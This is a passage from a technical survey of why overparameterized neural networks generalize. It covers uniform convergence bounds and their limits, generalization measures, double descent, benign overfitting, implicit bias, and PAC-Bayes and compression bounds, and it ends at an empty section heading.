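These experiments tested particular bounds, and a better choice of norm might have avoided the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no choice of hypothesis class can help. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number D of noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it determines the label. The noise part is Gaussian and independent of the label, with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32.

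A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each of the n examples. Its signal weights become 2nu. Its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000, we can compare the classifier's scores on three kinds of input, counting a positive score as support for the right label.

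On a new input, the signal weights contribute 2n · 2 · (1/n) = 4. The noise weights contribute a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is 1 here. The classifier errs only if the noise contribution is below −4, which happens about three times in 100,000.

On a training example, the signal again contributes 4. But the example's own noise vector is one of the thousand that make up the noise weights, and its product with itself adds about 32. The score is 36, give or take 1, so the training error is zero.

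The mirrored data set has the same labels and signal as the training set, but the sign of every noise coordinate is reversed. Each example's own noise now contributes −32 to its score, which is about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets every mirrored example wrong, although it is almost perfect on fresh data. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored data set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

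A uniform convergence bound with failure probability δ may ignore a set of unlucky training samples with total probability δ. For every other sample, it must bound the difference between test error and training error for every function in the class. Nagarajan and Kolter use the smallest class that could still give a guarantee for the training algorithm, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from those other samples.

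If δ is at most 1/4, a random sample is discarded with probability at most 1/4, and so is its mirror image, because the two have the same distribution. So in at least nearly half of all cases, both remain and the classifier behaves as described. For any such pair, the classifier trained on the original has a test error of at most ε and an error of 1 on the mirrored data set. The bound must cover the difference, so it is at least 1 − ε.

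Narrowing the class further does not help, because every classifier in it already has a tiny test error. Discarding some data sets does not help either, because each classifier has its own bad data set and the bound must discard the same data sets for every classifier.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a neural network trained in the ordinary way. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, and the task was to tell which sphere a point lay on. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs. Its test error fell as n^−0.5 as the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting data set was as likely as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that training finds boundaries that are simple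 on a large scale but have tiny kinks around the training points, too small to affect test error.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof concerns constructed settings. The network on the spheres adds experimental evidence, but nobody has proved the same for networks trained on photographs. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates the result by crediting Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. Their claim is narrower, and they say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

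The theorem also depends on the bound being two-sided, meaning that it limits how far test error can be above or below sample error. On the mirrored data set the classifier looks far worse than it is, which is harmless to anyone who wants a guarantee about test error. A one-sided bound need only rule out samples that make a classifier look better than it is. In the linear example every classifier in the class has a test error below ε, so a one-sided bound of ε holds trivially. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that no comparable impossibility result can hold for the one-sided version. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted the limitation, but they thought existing proof techniques would be hard to make purely one-sided. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

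Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied by applying uniform convergence to a stand-in for the learned classifier. They split the generalization gap into three differences:

- the learned classifier's test error minus the stand-in's test error
- the stand-in's test error minus its training error
- the stand-in's training error minus the learned classifier's training error

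Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle difference. A good stand-in makes more mistakes on the training data than the learned classifier does, but depends less on the details of the sample.

They illustrate this with the task of classifying strings of bits by whether ones or zeros are in the majority. The learned classifier is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training example. With 40 bits and 1,000 examples, its test error is below one in a billion, yet a two-sided uniform bound is close to 1, for the same reason as in the mirrored example. The stand-in keeps only some of the bits of each training example and redraws the rest at random. Its test error is the same on average, but it rarely fails on the flipped data because it no longer encodes the exact training examples. With 20 of the 40 bits redrawn, their formula bounds the expected gap at about 0.007.

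This keeps a role for uniform convergence, though a smaller one than before, since other arguments must control the remaining differences. Someone also has to find a suitable stand-in. For linear regression with more coefficients than examples, Negrea and colleagues use the solution that the method would have found if the labels had no noise. Any two-sided uniform bound on the actual solution stays above 1.5 times the variance of the label noise. With the stand-in, they showed that, under suitable conditions on the inputs, the expected test error falls to the noise variance, the lowest any predictor can achieve.

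Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead considered only functions that fit the given sample exactly, and proved a uniform guarantee for these in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The mirrored data set is no obstacle to this type of guarantee, because a classifier that gets every mirrored example wrong does not fit that set. Their bound depends on the size (norm) of the weights and is sharp enough to show that certain perfect fits to noisy data predict as well as possible. Norm-based bounds can therefore explain generalization in at least some settings with more parameters than data. These settings are linear and their inputs come from a known kind of distribution, so they are far from the setting of an image network.

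Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), first derives tighter uniform convergence bounds for deep networks and later shows the limits of all such bounds in the example settings. It then turns to estimating test error from unlabelled data, without any measure of complexity.

### Measuring the measures

Theorists often defended a vacuous bound by arguing that its formula might still contain the right quantities. If networks with smaller norms generalize better, a bound that contains those norms points to a cause even though its value is useless. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for 40 measures. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, with three options for each, which gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repetitions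 and a second data set of house numbers raised the total above 10,000. They trained the networks to the same low training loss and compared the measures with the generalization gaps.

Their score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. Perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores 0 on average. In the table below, sharpness measures how sensitive the training loss is to small changes in the weights, and the path norm combines the products of weights along all routes through the network.

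| Measure | τ with the generalization gap |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight | 0.484 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| A PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.537 |

The spectral norm bound, similar to the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, ranked about three in four pairs in the wrong order. For each of the seven training choices, it ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly, and it did worst on depth. So the measure that distinguished true labels from random ones was misleading about ordinary networks trained on true labels. Sharpness did best. For comparison, a ranking by the true gaps with a little random noise added scored 0.714.

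A measure can score high without a causal link to generalization. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore also scored each measure on groups of networks that differed in only one training choice. The score for the spectral bound was still negative, and the score for sharpness was still positive.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging results because a good average can hide complete failure in some situations. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. For each measure, they looked for the change that made it worst at predicting whether the generalization gap would rise or fall. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time under some change.

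This is a worst-case standard, applied to theories of generalization instead of to networks. Dziugaite and colleagues justify it by arguing that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, but they do not require any theory to work everywhere. Their detailed results are also more encouraging than the worst cases. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, norm-based measures did best on changes in learning rate, and some PAC-Bayes measures worked across many changes of width and depth.

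A norm can predict test error well without being a cause of it. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, so its test error cannot depend on the size of its weights. After a particular kind of training, though, the size of the weights reflects how hard the data were to separate, and a bound can use that connection. The connection may fail if the training changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found such failures in widely used measures. A small change to the learning rate, or a switch between variants of stochastic gradient descent, can reverse the trend of a network's path norm as data are added while barely affecting its performance.

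### Why no measure can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, offer a mathematical reason for these failures. They consider bounds that depend only on the function class, the training set and the learned function. They prove that if the VC dimension of the class is at least twice the number of examples, any such bound must be off by about 1/8 or more in many cases. It therefore cannot be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true test error for every learning method and every data source.

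The proof compares two situations. Suppose there are d possible inputs, the class can label them in every way, and the training set covers half of them. In the first situation, the true labelling is some function h, and the method returns h whenever h fits the data, so the test error is 0. In the second, the true labelling is random, and the method picks at random among the functions that fit the training set. Suppose it picks h. Then h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so the test error is about 1/4. The training set and the learned function are the same in both situations, so the bound has the same value in both and must be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

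Knowing the training method does not guarantee a tight bound. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a method learns some suitable collection of problems well, no bound for that method can be tight on all problems. In one example with 11 labels, close to the ten in CIFAR-10, an estimate of the test error comes within 0.45 of the truth at most 60% of the time. The example uses arithmetic functions, which are very different from classifying photographs, but some neural networks can learn functions of this kind.

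These theorems are also worst-case results over data sources, so they leave open whether a bound could be tight for photographs. Gastpar and colleagues say that it is debatable which published bounds their theorems cover, and that someone could reasonably not care whether a bound is tight in every setting. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound state either the data sources for which it should be tight or the assumptions it makes about the training method.

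Recent work has moved towards measures that describe one trained network at a time. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the gap of a fully connected network by roughly

√( (1/n) · Σ (width of the layer + width of the layer before) × effective dimension ),

where the sum runs over the layers and the effective dimension is the number of directions in which the layer's input signals vary appreciably. There is no product of norms, so the exponential growth with depth disappears. For five layers of width 1,024 and 50,000 examples, the formula gives 14.5 if the signals use all 1,024 directions and 1.4 if they use ten, before constants and logarithms. Li and Xu report that their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones, and that the measure fell as they made networks larger, as test error often does.

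The bound in the unconditional theorem depends on the unknown distribution of the data as well as the training sample. It can be computed from the sample alone if the sample represents the main directions of the network's signals accurately enough. Deriving this condition from simpler properties of the signals remains an open problem.

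## Why do networks that can memorize noise still generalize?

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro suggested in 2014 that training tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias when the training objective doesn't specify it. In linear models, they can derive it by hand.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, fit four training examples with a weighted sum of six input features, using weights w₁ to w₆. Features 1 to 4 each appear in only one training example, feature 5 appears only in a fifth example kept for testing, and feature 6 appears in all five. If we flip signs so that every label is 1, a perfect fit requires w₁ + w₆ = 1, w₂ + w₆ = 1, w₃ + w₆ = 1 and w₄ + w₆ = 1. The test prediction is w₅ + w₆, which should also be 1.

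Infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training examples perfectly. Setting the first four weights to 1 and the others to 0 memorizes the examples one by one and predicts 0 on the test example. Setting the first four to 2 and w₆ to −1 also fits, but it predicts −1. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest, reaches a different solution if it starts from zero. Each training example pushes up its own weight and also w₆, so w₆ grows four times as fast as each of the first four weights. The first four weights end at 0.2 and w₆ at 0.8, so the test prediction is 0.8. In a "random" version of the data, feature 6 is always zero. Gradient descent then sets the first four weights to 1 and learns nothing useful about the test example.

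The squared weights add up to 0.8 for the solution that gradient descent finds, 4 for the memorizing one and 17 for the one that predicts −1. No perfect fit has a sum below 0.8, so gradient descent has found the minimum-norm fit. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) and *Fit without fear* (2021) explain why this always happens in linear regression when the weights start at zero. Every update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights remain a combination of training inputs. Any other perfect fit differs from this one by a vector that changes no training prediction and is therefore at right angles to every training input. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding that vector makes the weight vector longer.

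The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Weights of (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1) give predictions of 0 on the training data, as zero weights do. Gradient descent from there ends at (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0, −0.2), which fits the training data perfectly and predicts −0.2 on the test example.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bounds the error of the minimum-norm fit by adding training examples one at a time and tracking how the fit changes. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if the inputs and the norm of the weights stay bounded. But the norm is a poor way to compare fits that use different features. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST digits exactly with a kernel model, which is linear in a very large set of features computed from the image. The minimum norm rose from about 220 on raw pixels to about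 390 after a wavelet transform, yet the transform halved the test error. The minimum-norm theorem also does not hold in general for deep networks, because their predictions are not linear in their weights.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied how this preference affects models as they grow. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with models made of N random features, each a fixed random function of the image, and learned only the weights on the features. When several settings of the weights fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As N grew, the test error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the model first fitted every training example but had no predictive ability. Beyond the threshold the error fell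 again, below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and random forests.

The norm of the weights peaked at the threshold too. Adding features beyond that point allows more perfect fits, so the smallest norm among them falls. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points on a curve, the norm was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features looked smoother.

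The textbook example of overfitting is a degree-nine polynomial fitted to ten points. It is exactly at the interpolation threshold, because a polynomial with ten coefficients can fit ten points perfectly in only one way. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) shows a degree-1,000 polynomial, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through all the training points and stays close to the true curve between them.

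For linear regression, theorists can calculate the double descent curve exactly. Suppose there are n examples and p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the true rule uses only the first 50 features, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Noise then adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error when p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1. Above the threshold, the minimum-norm fit also misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal, on average. The table gives the values for 100 examples.

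| Features | Error added by noise, in multiples of σ² | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

Near the threshold, the model can barely fit the data, and small errors in the labels change it drastically. Zhao explains that, in the bias-variance decomposition, the variance rises to a peak and then falls. But this model is useless at 10,000 features, because it spreads the signal as thinly as the noise. A very large model does well only if its features suit the problem.

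The threshold is hard to locate for a deep network. Belkin and colleagues expected it at roughly the number of examples times the number of categories, and their results on small networks matched. For ImageNet, that rule gives about a billion parameters. Yet Inception V3, which has about 24 million parameters, had already fitted 95% of ImageNet's labels after Zhang and colleagues randomized them.

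Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error near zero, instead of counting parameters. This number depends on the network, the data and the length of training. They proposed that test error peaks where it is close to the number of training examples, and tested the idea by training ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% or 20% of the labels wrong. Test error peaked at an intermediate network width. It also peaked in the middle of a single long training run, where the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again.

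More data can make a model worse, because it moves the peak in test error towards larger models. For some sizes of a translation model, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse results than training on 4,000. Without label noise, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis is informal. They have no principled way to decide how close to zero the training error must be, or how far from the threshold a model must be for growth to help reliably. Near the threshold, the hypothesis allows growth to either help or hurt. They call the mechanism in deep networks an open question, and the 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* still describes a complete theory as elusive.

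### When fitting noise does little harm

A model that fits noisy labels exactly has absorbed all of their errors. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this does little damage to the minimum-norm fit. Their answer depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose that they vary strongly in k directions and weakly, by equal amounts, in m others, where m is much larger than n. Up to constant factors, noise then adds

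σ² ( k/n + n/m )

to the expected squared error. With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and a million weak ones, this is 0.011σ². The k/n term is the ordinary cost of estimating ten coefficients from 1,000 noisy examples. The n/m term is the extra cost of fitting the noise exactly, and here it is only a tenth as large.

The weak directions make this possible because each training example has a nearly unique pattern in them. The fit uses that pattern to store the error in the example's label. A new example has a different pattern, so the stored errors hardly affect its prediction. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stored its training examples in a million noise coordinates in the same way, which is why it did well on fresh data and failed on the mirrored set.

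In the general theorem, the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … need not fall into two groups. The number of strong directions, k, is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest remaining variance. An effective rank, (Σλ)² / Σλ² with both sums over the remaining directions, replaces m. Fitting noise does little harm if and only if k is small compared with n and the effective rank is large compared with n. To preserve the signal, the sum of all the variances divided by the largest must also be small compared with n. If each weak direction has a hundred-thousandth of the variance of a strong one, a million of them have the total variance of only ten strong directions, and the fit shrinks the useful coefficients by about 1%.

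These conditions can easily fail. If the inputs have n directions of equal variance, noise adds at least a constant multiple of σ² to the error, no matter how large n is. If the data have infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, with variances proportional to 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), the added error vanishes only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Benign overfitting occurs under much broader conditions when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues left the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

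Memorizing noise does raise the test error of deep networks trained to a perfect fit. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error as the amount of data grows without limit. Benign methods approach the best possible error, catastrophic ones do no better than random guessing, and tempered ones fall in between. The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered. If 20% of the training labels are wrong, about 20% of its answers are wrong however much data it has, because it copies the label of one training example each time.

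Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew, so the networks were tempered. Networks trained with early stopping were benign. On a two-category version of MNIST, the same network was benign after one pass through the data and tempered after fitting the data perfectly. Many theorems on benign overfitting assume more dimensions than examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues keep the dimension fixed and let the number of examples grow.

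### A polynomial that prefers its lower terms

A model can prefer simple functions without excluding complicated ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with a polynomial of high degree trained to minimize

error on the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x costs 2 times its square, and the same coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 1,024 times its square. The polynomial therefore uses its higher terms only when the lower ones cannot fit the data. A version of degree 150 fitted simple data with a simple curve, followed complicated data reasonably well, and could also fit pure noise perfectly.

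Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalized polynomials of degrees 2 and 15 on three problems of varying complexity. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as the others at every training set size. Its penalty favors simpler functions without ruling out complicated ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. A low-degree polynomial has a hard bias because it cannot represent a complicated function even when one is needed to fit the data.

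Wilson slightly oversimplifies the penalty's effect, writing that if data lie on a straight line, the model will fit the line because it has the smallest penalty. With only two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and γ = 2, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty instead gives x a coefficient of about 1/2, x² about 1/4, x³ about 1/8, and so on. With γ = 100, the coefficient of x is 0.99 and the fit is almost a line. The simplicity of the fit depends on the strength of the penalty and the number of points.

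Ordinary deep networks have no such explicit penalty. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why a network would favor simple functions, or whether the functions that are simple for a network are the ones that fit real problems.

### Searching for bad solutions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched for networks that fit the training set perfectly but generalize badly. They added a term to the training loss that rewards wrong answers on extra examples from the same source. They first tried this on a toy problem with two categories of points arranged in a spiral, where ordinary training reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. After every tenth pass through the training data, they started a separate run with the altered loss from the current weights. Each run found a nearby solution with near-perfect training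 accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

They repeated the experiment on photographs of house numbers. Two networks with the same design and initial weights both reached 100% training accuracy, but one got 97.1% of new images right and the other 28.2%. Bad solutions therefore exist, and in the spiral problem they lay close to the whole path that training took, although ordinary training didn't reach them. But the altered loss pushed training towards bad solutions, so the search can't be used to estimate how common they are.

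Huang and colleagues argue that training misses bad solutions because they occupy far less volume than good ones. Around each solution, they measured the region of weights where the training loss stays below 0.1. For the house numbers, the regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce such a ratio. With 269,722 weights, the size of a network they trained on CIFAR-10, a region that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10 to the power 10,000 times the volume. On this view, training finds good solutions for much the same reason that a random search would.

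Other evidence supports this view. Huang and colleagues trained a network with 13 different optimizers, two of which did not use gradients in the usual way, and every resulting network generalized far better than a linear model of similar size. Wilson cites a 2022 experiment on small tasks by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they fitted the training data and obtained test accuracy competitive with gradient training. That experiment is evidence about the total volume of good and bad solutions, whereas Huang and colleagues compared individual regions without counting them. They also admit that they lack a proper definition of volume, since rescaling the weights can change it without changing what the network computes.

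Volume cannot be all that matters, since ordinary training can reach bad solutions from a bad starting point. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on the true ones. In the second stage, plain stochastic gradient descent fitted the true labels, but the networks generalized poorly, much as the six-weight model did when it started away from zero. Data augmentation and weight decay made good solutions easier to find.

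The preference for wide regions can also mislead. Huang and colleagues built a task in which a circle separates two categories of points, then moved the innermost rings of points closer together until there was almost no room for the circle between them. The networks stopped finding the circle and drew irregular boundaries around individual points, because those boundaries stayed further from most of the data.

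### Is any of this special to neural networks?

Wilson argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterized models are neither new nor peculiar to deep learning, and that older bounds, which penalize the complexity of the learned function, already describe them. One of the main examples is a Gaussian process, which predicts a new label by combining the training labels according to how similar the inputs are. It has no layers and learns no features. Wilson fitted one to CIFAR-10 with a growing share of altered labels, following *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), which combined ten such models, one for each category. The Gaussian process fitted every altered label, and its test accuracy was reasonable and declined steadily as the noise increased, the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues had found in networks. The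 probability that the model assigned to the training labels before seeing them fell as the labels became more random, so this quantity can be used to distinguish real labels from noise.

Earlier work also supports Wilson's view. Wilson traces double descent to work by Manfred Opper and others in 1989. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a theorist's working notes, adds that theorists proved decades ago that the nearest-neighbour rule, which memorizes its training data, has at most twice the best possible error given enough data.

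The notes also explain why classical statistics gave little warning. If a model fits noisy data exactly and then predicts fresh measurements at the same inputs, its squared error averages 2σ², because the old noise in its predictions adds to the new noise in the measurements. Every perfect fit has the same error at the old inputs, so a theory of prediction there cannot tell a good fit from a bad one. The fits differ only at new inputs. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) uses this distinction between old and new inputs to explain the surprise. The notes identify no contradiction with learning theory but express unease about how the parts fit together.

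The Gaussian process reproduces the pattern, so the pattern is not unique to networks. But this does not explain how accurate networks are. Huang and colleagues compared a network with a linear model of similar size on CIFAR-10. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the network got 92% of the test images right and the linear model got 49%.

Some of this advantage comes from the design of the network, before any training. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) compares trained networks with the Gaussian processes that correspond to infinitely wide versions of them. The lowest CIFAR-10 test errors among models that fitted the training set perfectly were:

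| Design | Gaussian process | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.06% | 45.52% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 22.57% | 14.85% |

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, and pooling averages the results over positions. Switching to this design cut the Gaussian process's error almost in half. Training improved the convolutional network further, whereas the trained fully connected network did worse than its Gaussian process. So the useful bias comes partly from the architecture and partly from how training interacts with it, and a general preference for simple functions doesn't explain either in detail.

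Wilson concedes much of this, listing feature learning among the things that do set deep networks apart and calling it an open question why larger networks seem to prefer compressible solutions more strongly.

Chatterjee and Zielinski look for the answer in the gradients, which give the weight changes that would reduce the error on each training example. If many examples have similar gradients, the combined change is large and depends little on any one example, as with the weight w₆ in their small model. They measured this agreement in several image networks and found very different values for real and random data. Suppressing weight changes that came from only a few examples reduced overfitting.

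Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Classical Bayesian statistics penalizes a model with d parameters by (d/2) ln n for its complexity, where n is the number of data points. Sumio Watanabe replaced d/2 with a quantity that can be much smaller when many settings near a solution are equivalent. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, presents this as why networks generalize. But the theory describes Bayesian inference, and the introduction lists the theory's uncertain connection to stochastic gradient descent as the biggest source of doubt.

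### The trained network and the shape of the data

Li and Xu (2026) tested whether training reduces a network's complexity. Their generalization bound depends on how many directions the network's internal signals use. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, and the later layers of one 4,096 units wide used only 12 to 22 directions. Li and Xu's overall complexity measure fell by orders of magnitude during training, while the VC dimension stayed essentially the same.

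They also trained ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10. From 20 layers to 110, the number of parameters rose from 269,000 to 1.7 million, and the generalization gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. The complexity measure rose at first but fell overall, from 8.8 million to 2.6 million. In the MNIST networks, the measure fell steadily with width, but the gap moved between 1.6 and 2.2 points without a clear trend. The values are still too large for a guarantee, because with 50,000 training images, a complexity of 2.6 million gives a limit of about 7 before constants, and the gap cannot exceed 1.

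Chatterjee and Zielinski's pair of toy data sets suggests that the data matter as much as the training method. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) prove how generalization bounds depend on the distribution of the inputs, for networks with two layers of weights and more parameters than examples. The networks are trained by gradient descent with a step size that keeps it out of sharply curved regions of the loss. If the inputs lie in a mixture of low-dimensional balls, the bound depends on that low dimension and not on the number of input coordinates. If the inputs spread evenly in all directions, the bounds get worse as more of the inputs lie close to the surface of a sphere.

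A ReLU unit responds only to inputs on one side of a flat boundary. If the training points lie on a sphere, such a boundary can separate one point from all the others, so a unit can memorize one example without affecting the rest. Points in the interior of a ball are harder to isolate, and gradient descent then tends to learn patterns that many examples share. This fits how easily Zhang and colleagues' networks memorized images of Gaussian noise, since Gaussian points in many dimensions lie close to a sphere. Nobody has yet extended the theorems behind this explanation to the deep networks of the 2016 experiments.

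## Are there now bounds that are not vacuous, and do they explain anything?

Trained networks seem to favour simple functions on real data, although they can also fit noise. A bound can use this by giving simple functions a larger share of the permitted failure probability δ, which gives them a narrower margin than complicated ones.

### A separate margin for each function

Before seeing any data, give each function h in the class a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. The class may be infinite, as long as one can list its members one by one. Then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each function with failure probability δP(h). The chances of failure add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

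test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. It replaces the ln|H| in the finite-class bound with ln(1/P(h)), so the margin depends on the function's weight P(h) rather than the size of the class. The two bounds agree if every weight is 1/|H|. As before, the choice among the functions may depend on the data in any way. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with a weight of one in a million gets a margin of 0.013, and one with a weight of 10 to the power −1,000 gets 0.15.

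The weights form a prior. Wilson stresses that the prior need not be correct and that the training method need not use it. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but still valid. The only requirement is that the prior not depend on the data in the bound.

Computer files provide a convenient prior. Take a file format in which no valid file is the beginning of another. The chance that fair coin tosses spell out a particular file of C bits is 2 to the power −C. One sequence of tosses cannot begin with two different valid files, so these chances add up to at most 1 and can serve as prior probabilities. A function h stored in C bits then has ln(1/P(h)) of about 0.693C. Ordinary formats need a small correction of about 2 ln C to mark where the file ends. The smallest possible C is the length of the shortest program that produces the function, called its Kolmogorov complexity. This length cannot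 be computed in general, but the length of any actual file gives an upper limit on it.

Suppose someone trains a network on 50,000 examples and then compresses it to 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits. Then 0.693C is 11,090, the correction is 19 and ln(1/δ) is 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 gives 0.111, whose square root is 0.33, so the compressed network's test error exceeds its training error by at most 0.33. For the small Inception network stored at 32 bits per parameter, the bound still gives a margin of 19.

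A bound of this kind also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Short files are too few to reproduce more than a tiny fraction of the possible labellings of the CIFAR-10 training set, so a file that reproduces a random labelling almost always needs at least 20.8 kilobytes, which gives a margin above 1. If the true labels follow a pattern, a much shorter file may reproduce them.

### From one network to a distribution

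A neural network often works almost as well after small changes to its weights, so a file that records every weight exactly contains unnecessary detail. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid charging for it (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They apply to a randomized classifier, which draws a fresh network from a distribution Q for each prediction. In the version that David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, with probability at least 1 − δ,

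average test error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ),

where the averages are over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over those draws and measures how far Q departs from the prior. If Q always picks the same function, this is ln(1/P(h)) again. If Q picks equally among 1,000 functions that all have the weight P(h), it is lower by ln 1,000, or 6.9.

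The reduction is large for networks with many weights. Suppose the prior for each weight is a bell curve. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can keep that same curve in Q and add nothing to the divergence. A weight whose spread must shrink to a tenth of the prior's adds about 1.8, even if its mean stays the same. The bound therefore depends on how precisely training has fixed the weights and how far it has moved them.

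Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They extended an idea that John Langford and Rich Caruana had applied to networks with two hidden units. They first trained each network in the ordinary way, on 55,000 MNIST images, to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Then they searched for the Q with the lowest bound, starting from the trained weights and adjusting the average and spread of every weight. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, which are independent of the data.

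For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, equivalent to a file of about 930 bytes. The bound on the test error was 0.161, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The randomized network's measured test error was 0.034, and the original network's was 0.018. The bounds for six networks ranged from 0.161 to 0.223, and the highest was for the largest network, with 2.4 million parameters. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the margin added to the training error rose to 1.352, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

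### Image networks

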